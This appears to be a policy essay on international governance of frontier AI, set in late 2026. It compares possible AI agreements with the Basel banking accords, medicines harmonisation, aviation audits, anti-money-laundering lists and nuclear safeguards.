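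Frontier AI in 2026 fits the right-hand column quite well. The United States has Pax Silica, China has its partnerships, and the EU has a law it hopes others will copy. The Chapel Hill statement, like the earlier texts that the United States and China both signed, requires very little.

The theory fits less well in other respects. Market size is a poor measure of power over frontier AI, since the EU has a huge market but few leading developers. Agreement among the great powers may also stop being enough. If training keeps getting cheaper, a project in a smaller country could build a dangerous model before the great powers notice and can apply pressure.

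Drezner's account is also easy to defend after the fact, because whenever an agreement fails, one can conclude that the great powers' interests differed. The account is more useful if one states those interests in advance. For example, the United States and China would both give up little by keeping weapons advice from terrorists, so his account implies that they will agree on that before they agree on limits to training.

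### What middle powers can do

Some people think middle powers can shape the rules without waiting for the United States and China. These countries could use access to their markets, chipmaking equipment, researchers or data centres as leverage.

Middle powers have more leverage over AI developers when they act together, because a developer that refuses their rules risks losing all their markets. Suppose a rule on audits and incident reports would cost a developer $1 billion a year, and the developer earns $500 million a year in each of six countries. It would leave a single country that adopted the rule, but it would comply if all six did, because leaving them all would cost it $3 billion a year. But if the six countries demanded a long delay that would cost it $10 billion, it would leave all of them. Middle powers can therefore probably obtain information and outside checks, but not a pause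 in development.

Chip-making equipment looks like a stronger source of leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, which has done more to slow Chinese chip-making than any AI declaration. But it did so under American pressure, and withholding the machines from the United States would be much harder, because they contain American parts and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence.

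Using such a lever against China can also backfire. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers ran short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Data centres give Gulf states some influence, since a host government can set conditions on what companies train there. But the best chips in them come from American companies, and the US government can restrict who rents those chips. The United Arab Emirates attended the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 without signing, according to Asia Times, but it had joined by the following June and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

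Talent is the weakest of these levers, because researchers can move and democratic governments cannot easily stop them. Governments can hire some of them, though, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Burnham wants to act as an "honest broker", using the institute's expertise and Britain's ties to the EU, the United States and China. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", so Burnham may have more success negotiating rules on cyberattacks and weapons than on loss of control.

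Drezner's theory seems the better guide to limits on what the leading developers build. The case for middle powers is stronger for tests, incident reports and audits, where several medium-sized markets could set a common standard that companies could meet at modest cost. Middle powers can also draft a detailed agreement in advance, so that the great powers have one ready to sign if an accident changes their minds.

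### Limits that governments already accept

Governments give up some control when they gain something they cannot get alone. Members of the World Trade Organization accept that a panel may rule against their laws, because they want other members' markets to stay open. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, almost every country lets international inspectors visit certain chemical plants in return for some assurance that its neighbours are not making nerve gas.

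Countries have allowed inspections even where military secrets are at stake. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases between 2011 and 2020. They could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure called managed access. It lets a country cover equipment or remove sensitive papers during some inspections, provided it shows inspectors in other ways that it is complying.

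Inspecting an AI model carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting an aircraft. A rival who saw an airliner's engines and maintenance records would still need factories and years of experience to copy it, and much of its design is not secret because airliners are sold openly. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so anyone with access to the file could copy the whole product onto a portable drive.

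Some secrets are small enough for an inspector to remember without copying anything, such as a training method that cuts costs by two-thirds. Inspection questions can also be sensitive, because a good test of weapons knowledge shows which information an attacker lacks. A foreign inspector at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI might also learn about systems related to those used by the American armed forces, because the Pentagon awarded contracts to all four companies in 2025.

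Under managed access, inspectors could run agreed tests on a sealed computer and take away only the scores, much as the New START inspectors took away a number. This would protect the weights and most of the training methods. But a rival would still learn how capable the model is, and a government that sees its lead as a matter of national security may not want to disclose even that.

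## What did harmonising banking and medicines rules achieve?

Banking supervisors and medicines regulators have both written common international rules without a treaty. In each case, specialists from a few rich countries drafted the text, their governments applied it at home, and many other countries copied it later. The banking rules spread quickly but failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The medicines rules have held up better, perhaps because they attempt less.

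### The 1988 Basel Accord

A bank's capital is roughly the money that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses first. If a bank has $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital, it can lose $8 million on those loans and still repay its depositors and lenders.

The Basel Committee is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* dates it to the end of 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel Accord, set a minimum for large international banks:

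capital needed = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

| $100 million lent to | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100% | $8 million |
| Home buyers, as mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Banks in rich countries | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Governments of rich countries | Usually 0% | Nothing |

Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply. National supervisors could demand more than 8%, so the rule was only a common minimum. The committee's stated aims were a more stable banking system and fairer competition between banks from different countries. Scholars still argue about which mattered more.

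### Who gained from it?

The push for international rules on bank capital came from Washington. In 1982 Latin American governments began to have trouble paying their debts. Oatley reports in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund to help the debtors keep paying, but in return it wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese rivals, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international deal.

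The banks' argument about Japan had merit. American banks had to hold capital of at least 6% of their assets and Japanese banks only about 2%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*. With $1 billion of capital, an American bank could hold about $17 billion of assets and a Japanese bank about $50 billion.

Talks in the committee went slowly. In 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, suggested a 5% minimum, but the other central bank governors rejected it (Amrein, 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). The Americans then negotiated with the UK outside the committee. On 8 January 1987 the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced that the two countries' regulators had agreed on a common measure. Japan joined them later that year, and the full committee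 reached agreement in December.

*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that the Accord offered no joint gains. On this account, other governments agreed only after Washington used its market power to make the old arrangements impossible to keep. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) describes that power as the threat of exclusion from the American market.

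Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, also rejects the idea that every country gained, but explains the spread of the rules differently. Banks lend to one another constantly and cannot easily see how safe the borrower is. Once New York and London had a standard, a bank that did not meet it looked risky, so governments elsewhere copied the standard to protect their own banks' reputations. Earlier work by the political scientist Ethan Kapstein is closer to the more flattering view that supervisors cooperated because international banking had created dangers none of them could handle alone.

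Simmons better explains what happened after 1988. By 1994, 92% of 129 surveyed countries mostly used a risk-weighted approach like Basel's, and most of them had taken no part in the negotiations. American threats can hardly account for all of that. Oatley and Nabors are more convincing on why the Americans acted in 1987, but they may overstate what the Americans achieved. Blom mentions off-the-record interviews from the 1990s that contradict the claim that the United States pushed costs onto competitors. The Accord also contained a large concession to Japan, whose banks owned shares that had risen far above their purchase price. Banks could count 45% of such gains as capital, so a bank with $4 billion of unrealised gains could add as much as $1.8 billion to its capital.

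The Accord may still have served the common good. A 1999 working paper for the committee found that the average capital ratio of large banks in its member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The Accord probably contributed to this rise, though some banks might have built up capital without it.

### How banks got round the risk weights

Every company loan had the same risk weight, whether the borrower was a secure multinational or a heavily indebted start-up. A bank earned more interest from the start-up without having to hold more capital, so the rule made risky lending more attractive.

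Banks could also reduce the capital they needed by repackaging their loans. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of mortgages, which need $4 million of capital. It sells them to a separate company, which turns them into securities that pay out as the homeowners pay their mortgages. Later rules gave highly rated securities a weight of 20%, so if a rating agency gives these a high grade, a bank that buys them needs only $1.6 million of capital. The borrowers and houses are the same. With its original $4 million, the bank can hold $250 million of these securities, and a loss of 1.6% would wipe out the capital behind them.

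By around 2000 the Federal Reserve estimated that securities used to reduce capital requirements in this way were worth more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. Oatley points out that banks could sell only their good loans at low cost to themselves, so the loans they kept got worse on average while their official capital ratios stayed the same.

Supervisors knew about this but took years to respond. The committee proposed a second accord, Basel II, in June 1999 and published it in June 2004. German officials held up the proposals to protect an advantage for their own banks, and American and European negotiators argued over whether banks could rate their own borrowers. Basel II let large banks calculate risk with their own models if their supervisors approved. These banks usually needed less capital than under the standard weights, according to *Pitfalls of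 Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019).

### A mistake made everywhere at once

American house prices fell in 2007, and nobody knew which banks owned the worst mortgages. Lenders stopped renewing short-term loans, so banks had to sell securities into a falling market. The Bank for International Settlements says banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too few assets they could quickly turn into cash. Many people also stopped believing the banks' published capital ratios. In *Faulty Basel*, Levinson (2010) called the crisis the failure of an ambitious experiment in financial diplomacy.

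Romano goes further, arguing that harmonisation itself helped to spread the disaster. "When regulation harmonizes, flawed policies can magnify systemic risk," Romano said in a lecture reported by the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015). The Basel weights rewarded banks everywhere for buying the same securities, so when those securities collapsed, banks in many countries were in trouble at the same time. Under more varied rules, the crisis might have stayed largely in the United States. Romano's main evidence is that banks, which were subject to Basel, held more of these securities on average than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which were not.

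One objection is that banks would copy each other even without common rules, because a manager who loses money on the same investment as everyone else is less likely to be sacked, and a government is more likely to rescue many banks than one. Romano accepts this but argues that the low risk weights steered banks towards particular assets.

Another reply is that the fault lay with governments that treated the Accord's minimum as a target, since the Accord allowed countries to be stricter. Canada used Basel too, but its regulator expected a capital ratio of 10% and limited banks' total borrowing, and no Canadian bank failed. American regulators could have demanded more capital for risky mortgages but did not, partly because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes.

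Varied rules also have a drawback. Oatley, who is sceptical of global banking rules, concedes that banks may move business to countries with easier ones. Oatley therefore suggests agreeing on broad principles and reviewing each country's rules internationally. Romano's earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, makes a similar proposal but starts from common rules. Countries would keep the Basel rules as a default but could depart from them if other members approved, and would lose that permission if the departure increased the danger to the whole system.

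Romano seems right that the risk weights made the 2008 crisis wider, although nobody can test by how much. The argument applies best to rules that steer firms towards particular choices. Romano says a plain borrowing limit, which ignores how risky each asset is supposed to be, would not have pushed every bank into mortgage securities.

### Basel III and its reviewers

The committee's next version, Basel III, includes such a limit and also requires banks to hold more and better-quality capital and a minimum stock of easily sold assets. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) complained that it still did not address the danger of large banks being so alike.

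From 2012 the committee also checked whether its members had done what they agreed to. By 2016 teams of supervisors had examined every member's main capital rules, and many countries corrected their rules during the reviews. In 2014 the committee rated the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant". One reason for the EU's low rating was a 25% discount on the capital needed for loans to small businesses, according to GlobalCapital's *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception*. The EU kept the discount. Peer review could embarrass governments into fixing technical gaps, but could not make them give up policies that their voters and banks liked.

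The United States, which did most to start the Basel system, will have taken at least nine years to apply the final part of Basel III, which the committee completed in 2017. American agencies first proposed rules in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, and the banks campaigned hard against them. On 19 March 2026 the agencies made what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* describes this version as considerably more favourable to most banks. Together with other recent changes, it would cut the core capital that banks must hold by 5.6% to 7.9%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*. The agencies took comments until 18 June 2026, and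 final rules would take effect two quarters after adoption.

### How regulators and drug companies write rules together

Medicines regulators had a simpler problem. In the 1980s, companies that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States, Europe and Japan often had to repeat tests because each regulator wanted them done differently. For example, American officials generally wanted dogs to receive a drug for 12 months to reveal slow poisoning, while European officials accepted six.

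In 1990 the three regulators and the three associations of drug manufacturers set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Industry scientists sit on the drafting groups alongside officials. A guideline goes through five steps:

1. A working group of regulators and industry experts agrees on a technical text.
2. The council's members confirm that the experts agree, and the regulators endorse a draft.
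3. Each regulator consults the public in its own country or region, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulators alone adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

In 1998, the council settled on nine months for the dog studies. Its most useful product is probably the Common Technical Document of 2000, a standard layout for applications to sell a drug. The document has shared sections for summaries, manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and human trials, and a separate section for the forms each regulator requires. A company can write most of the application once and submit it in many countries.

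Each regulator still makes its own decision. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared a protein from patients' brains. Six months later the EU's expert committee recommended refusing it, because the trials had not shown clearly that patients benefited. The two regulators had much the same evidence but disagreed about how much was enough.

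### Did it save money and time?

Shared formats and fewer repeated studies must have saved companies something, and they spared many animals. It is much harder to say how much sooner patients got their medicines, because companies and regulators changed many other things in the same years. Most estimates of the savings come from people with a stake in the system.

Japan's experience suggests that common paperwork was not enough to prevent delays. Japan was a founding member of the effort to harmonise medicines rules, yet in the mid-2000s new drugs still reached its patients more than two years after they reached American patients. Some companies applied late, and the regulator had too few reviewers. The delay shrank after Japan began a programme in 2007 to roughly double its reviewing staff.

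Regulators took even longer to trust other countries' inspectors. The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 that was meant to let each rely on the other's inspections of drug factories, but they never fully applied that part of it. They tried again in 2017. American officials assessed every EU country's inspectorate before the new arrangement covered all of them in July 2019, 29 years after the ICH was founded.

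Membership grew slowly too. The council reorganised itself in 2015, partly to admit more countries, and the regulators of Brazil and South Korea joined the following year. China's regulator joined in June 2017. A year later, the Chinese regulator set out when it would accept data from trials abroad, which made it easier for foreign companies to apply there. Chinese companies that wanted to sell new drugs abroad also had a reason to follow the guidelines. China adopted the early guidelines even though it had not helped to write them, but this took 27 years.

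### Too close to the industry?

For its first 25 years, the ICH had its secretariat at the drug industry's international federation in Geneva, and critics thought this had influenced the results. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that the council had lowered safety standards and presented this as scientific progress, citing the shorter animal studies among other examples. Defenders replied that experts had compared past studies and found little extra value in the longest ones. Both claims can be partly true. The participating companies gained from every study the council dropped, but unnecessary studies also delay treatment.

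The World Health Organization also objected in the same year that some ICH quality standards suited rich companies making new drugs. It warned that poorer countries that adopted them could force local makers of cheap generic medicines out of business without making patients safer. Generic manufacturers did not become ICH members until after the 2015 reform.

Only regulators control step 4, which is the main protection against industry influence. In the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, company experts would write drafts without needing approval from public officials.

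### How similar is AI?

| | Banking, 1988 | Medicines, 1990 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the leading firms were | A dozen rich countries, with New York and London dominant | Mainly the United States, Europe and Japan | Mainly the United States and China |
| What specialists could measure | Capital well, risk roughly | Effects on patients, through long trials | Computation well, dangerous abilities poorly |
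| How fast rules went out of date | Within years | Often over decades | Within months |
| What outsiders gained by joining | Other banks' trust | Easier access to large markets | Not yet clear |

Fewer countries have leading firms at stake in AI, which ought to make agreement easier. But the Basel negotiations began with a 1987 deal between the United States and Britain, two friendly governments that controlled the markets everyone else needed. A similar deal on AI would not have the same effect on China, whose developers can do without American and British customers. The equivalent deal for AI would have to be between the United States and China.

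Simmons's market pressure may also be weaker for AI. A bank avoids lending to an unsafe bank because it could lose money. A company that buys an AI service has a similar reason to avoid one that leaks its data, but it loses nothing directly if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Customers might therefore help spread common rules on security and reliability, but governments would still need to back limits on AI help with making weapons.

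The clearest warning from banking is about measurement. Supervisors could count capital fairly well, but the risk weights were partly guesses, and banks made money by exploiting the errors. Training computation is also easy to count, but any rule that treats it as a measure of danger gives developers a reason to build dangerous models with less of it. Medicines regulators have better evidence, since they can compare thousands of treated patients with thousands of untreated ones, but even they did not try to agree on a common level of acceptable risk.

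Both schemes were also slow. Basel II took five years from proposal to publication. The ICH's 1996 guideline on running clinical trials got its first major update 20 years later. AI rules would need to change faster, which is another reason to let specialists update the technical limits without reopening the whole agreement.

Identical AI tests could also produce Romano's problem. Suppose three countries each test every new model, and each test misses a dangerous one 10% of the time. A dangerous model would get past all three countries 10% of the time if they use the same test, but only 0.1% of the time if they use three unrelated tests. Real tests would share some blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller. Using different tests would also cause more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, a safe model has about a 14% chance of being flagged by at least one of three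 unrelated tests.

A reasonable compromise would be one common test that every country accepts, plus a secret test that each country designs for itself. Developers could not train their models to pass the secret tests, and each country would have to share anything it found with the others. Harmonising incident reports or the layout of test results is much less dangerous, because a shared form does not push developers towards the same design. The ICH's dossier is a good model for these reports and layouts.

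### London in 2009 and Manchester in 2027

Britain has led the G20 through a global problem before. In April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Gordon Brown hosted the group's leaders in London. They promised $1.1 trillion to support the world economy and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules. The Basel Committee admitted China, India, Brazil and other large economies the same year. It announced the new minimum capital requirements for banks in September 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul that November.

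That is a less encouraging precedent for Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact than it looks, because most of the conditions were different. Leaders in 2009 had just watched banks fail and were spending public money to save others. AI has caused serious incidents but nothing comparable. The Basel Committee had been meeting for 34 years and already had a formula for bank capital, so its members could negotiate over the numbers in it. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the testing network that might write one does not include China. The United States wanted tougher banking rules in 2009, but in 2026 it opposes new bodies to oversee AI.

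Two features of the London summit would still be worth copying. The leaders left specialists to set the numbers in the capital rules. They also created the Financial Stability Board, which has no power to bind anyone, by adding members and duties to an existing forum. Washington might accept a similar enlargement of the AI testing network more readily than a new institution. It would also suit Burnham, who told reporters in September that he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to offer President Trump a measured approach, as Stanciuc reported.

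The Basel Committee took 17 months after the London summit to produce its numbers. Specialists who started after the Manchester summit in November 2027 and took as long would finish in April 2029. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would by then need almost 80% less computation to produce the abilities that had worried the leaders in Manchester. Britain would do better to start the specialists' work when it takes the chair and use the summit to approve their first draft.

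## What did inspection and sanctions achieve in aviation, money laundering and nuclear safeguards?

The Basel Committee could embarrass a government that broke its rules but could not punish it. The regimes for aviation safety, money laundering and nuclear materials go further, because outsiders inspect countries and a country that does badly can lose flights, foreign capital or nuclear supplies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named the bodies behind all three as models for an AI organisation. Each regime changed what many governments did, but had much less success with those that were determined to cheat or powerful enough to ignore the penalty.

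### Aviation: common standards and public scores

The 1944 Chicago Convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 members. Three of its articles matter most here. They appear in the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1953):

- **Article 37:** countries agree to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts common standards on matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and accident investigations.
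- **Article 33:** countries must recognise the certificates and licences issued by an aircraft's home country, as long as that country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.
- **Article 38:** a country that cannot or will not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO must tell every other country.

When ICAO raises the training that pilots need, a country can legally keep its old, lower requirement if it gives notice. But other countries no longer have to accept the licences of its newly trained pilots, who can fly abroad only with the permission of each country they enter.

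ICAO has audited its members since 1999. The auditors examine governments and leave it to each government to inspect its own airlines. As ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains, they work through up to 790 standard questions, such as whether the country has enough qualified inspectors and makes airlines fix faults. The score is a simple percentage:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

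The world average score in 2025 was 69%, according to ICAO. A country with satisfactory answers to 483 of 700 applicable questions would get that score. Anyone can look up a country's results on the agency's website.

Between 2014 and 2024, the average ICAO audit score for 159 countries rose from 62.5% to 68.7%, but most of the progress was in work a government can do from an office. Scores for laws, regulations, organisation, staff qualifications and technical guidance rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while those for licensing, surveillance and fixing known safety problems rose by only 3.7. When ICAO audited countries again, 50 scores rose and 39 fell, with the falls averaging about 15 points.

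A published score can be badly out of date. ICAO carried out only 20 audits and other checks in 2025, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026), and at that rate it would need almost ten years to reach every member once. Scores can change much sooner. Nigeria's rose from 70% to 91% in under three years, according to Izuora's *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (2026).

### Losing the right to fly

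ICAO can report a country's failings to the other members, but the United States and the EU impose the penalties that airlines fear.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published ratings of other countries' regulators since 1994. A Category 2 rating means that a country lacks the necessary laws or that its regulator falls short in areas such as expertise or record-keeping (FAA, 2019). The country's airlines cannot then start new flights to the United States (Flight Safety Foundation, *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating*, 2019). A rating applies to every airline in the country, so a well-run airline has a reason to press its government for better inspectors. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after passing a new aviation law.

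The EU has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006. In June 2026 it banned 154, and The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reported that 126 of them came from 16 countries whose regulators the European Commission considered inadequate. In a survey cited in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline.

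The European Commission says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the EU air safety list. Kyrgyzstan's case partly supports this. Its regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines as part of its effort to end the ban, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The EU lifted the ban in June 2026, but only after 20 years. The list also includes 22 Russian airlines, which had little to lose from being listed because the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian planes after the invasion of Ukraine.

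### Did the audits make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer since the audits began. In 2025 airlines had four fatal accidents on about 38 million flights, down from ten the year before. (Deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people.)

It is harder to say how much of the long-term improvement came from the audits. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found a relationship between countries' compliance with ICAO standards and deaths in commercial aviation, but national income and population mattered too. Spence's earlier thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, whatever a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry. This is encouraging, but compliance may not explain all of the difference, because a government that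 trains its inspectors well probably also runs better airports and air traffic control. ICAO itself attributes part of the improvement to better technology.

Mutual recognition has also failed seriously. After the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators elsewhere largely relied on its judgment. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European officials did their own review before letting it fly again. An audit of the FAA as a whole would probably not have revealed the plane's flaw, because auditors check how a regulator works and do not redo its technical decisions.

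### Money laundering: a list that banks enforce

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from disguising where their money came from, and it later took on terrorist financing too. It is not based on a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations, either as members or through its regional partner bodies. Under these recommendations, for example, banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and governments should make terrorist financing a crime.

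Experts from other countries visit each country and rate its laws against the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Since 2013 they have also rated how well its system works in practice, on 11 measures. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines. Inspectors return to check the work before the country comes off the list. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a blacklist.

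Although the FATF does not tell banks to avoid grey-listed countries, many banks are wary because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. In 2024, for example, TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls. Foreign banks may therefore ask more questions about a payment from a listed country, charge more for it or refuse it.

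In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that after the FATF began publishing its current lists in 2010, listed countries were quicker than others to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met its standard. Thailand shows how this pressure can work. The FATF listed it in 2010 and moved it to a more serious list in 2012. Thai banks, worried about their foreign business, wanted the government to act. Parliament passed the necessary laws in early 2013, and Thailand came off the list that June.

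The best-known estimate of the cost, from Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), is that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The true figure may be lower, because the FATF tends to list countries with weak governments, and investors might be leaving those countries anyway. An earlier study by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no clear general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows. Morse's result does not depend on the exact cost, however, because governments may act on the cost they fear.

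### Laws without enforcement

Critics say that countries pass the laws the FATF wants but do little to apply them, and the FATF's own figures support this. In a 2022 review, it found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries assessed for effectiveness scored low or moderate on how well banks and other businesses were preventing money laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system.

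The grey list can produce enforcement when a country's action plan requires it. Pakistan, on the list from 2018 to 2022, had to show prosecutions as well as new laws. In 2020 its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism, after he had avoided such a conviction for years. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The objection is therefore stronger against judging countries by their statutes than against the list itself.

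Powerful countries face less pressure. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never grey-listed the country. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from it.

### Nuclear safeguards: checking what countries declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most of its authority comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries that joined without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many also gained some assurance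 that their neighbours were not building a bomb.

Nuclear safeguards are based on accounting for material. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the country's records. They look mainly for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

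Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings there. Inspectors found out how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

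In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in response. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to detect microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining remains voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021, after which the agency could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making.

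### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told the inspectors that it had separated plutonium once, in a small amount. Their samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the IAEA demanded access to those sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

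North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

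The inspectors caught the false declaration within months, but the response failed because China was unwilling to back severe sanctions and a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. North Korea also traded so little that exclusion from markets hurt it less than it would have hurt most countries.

The treaty's overall record is better than these cases suggest. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for countries with little interest in them being more likely to join. Alliances and American pressure also helped, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of the inspections.

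### How AI compares

| | Aviation | Money laundering | Nuclear safeguards | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors observe? | Aircraft, records and the regulator's work | Bank records, but most laundering stays hidden | Declared material very well, secret sites poorly | Large data centres well, dangerous abilities poorly |
| How many sites matter? | 193 national regulators | Many thousands of banks and other firms | About 1,300 facilities and other locations | A handful of developers and their data centres, but probably more later |
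| Does exclusion from a market hurt? | Yes, if a country's airlines want to fly to rich countries | Yes, for countries that need foreign banks | Yes, for countries that need imported fuel or reactors | Yes for most countries, much less for the United States and China |
| Do great powers accept inspection? | Yes, of their regulators | Yes, but the list has mostly hit weaker countries | Only at civilian sites they offer | No binding foreign inspection |
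| How fast do the rules change? | About two years for a new standard | Major revisions every six to nine years, with amendments in between | Over decades | They would need updating within months |

The role of the great powers is the most worrying difference. Nuclear inspectors spend most of their time in countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so copying this arrangement would put the strictest inspections on countries that have few such developers.

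AI seems to have the advantage of fewer sites to inspect. Belfield argues that regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Each sensitive item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper, and Belfield accepts that it would also weaken if developers could spread a training run over many sites.

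### What is worth copying

The duty to report differences under Article 38 is probably the easiest feature to transfer. Suppose countries agreed to require extra safeguards when 20% of novices succeed on a biology test, and one country kept a trigger of 25%. That country would notify a small secretariat within 60 days, and developers and other governments could see the difference in a register. Even a government as protective of its sovereignty as the United States was at Chapel Hill might accept this, because it would keep the final say over its own law. The register would still have gaps, because some countries would fail to report. In aviation, more than 60% of audited countries have an effective system for identifying and reporting differences, but a large minority do not.

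Audits of regulators should also transfer fairly well to AI, and some proposals for certifying countries already use the idea. An auditor could ask the EU's AI Office how many specialists it employs, which models it examined and what it did about bad results, without seeing a model's weights. If frontier developers were based in only six jurisdictions, auditors could visit all six every year and still make far fewer visits than ICAO does. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, they should also pick a few of the regulator's technical decisions and have someone else repeat the tests.

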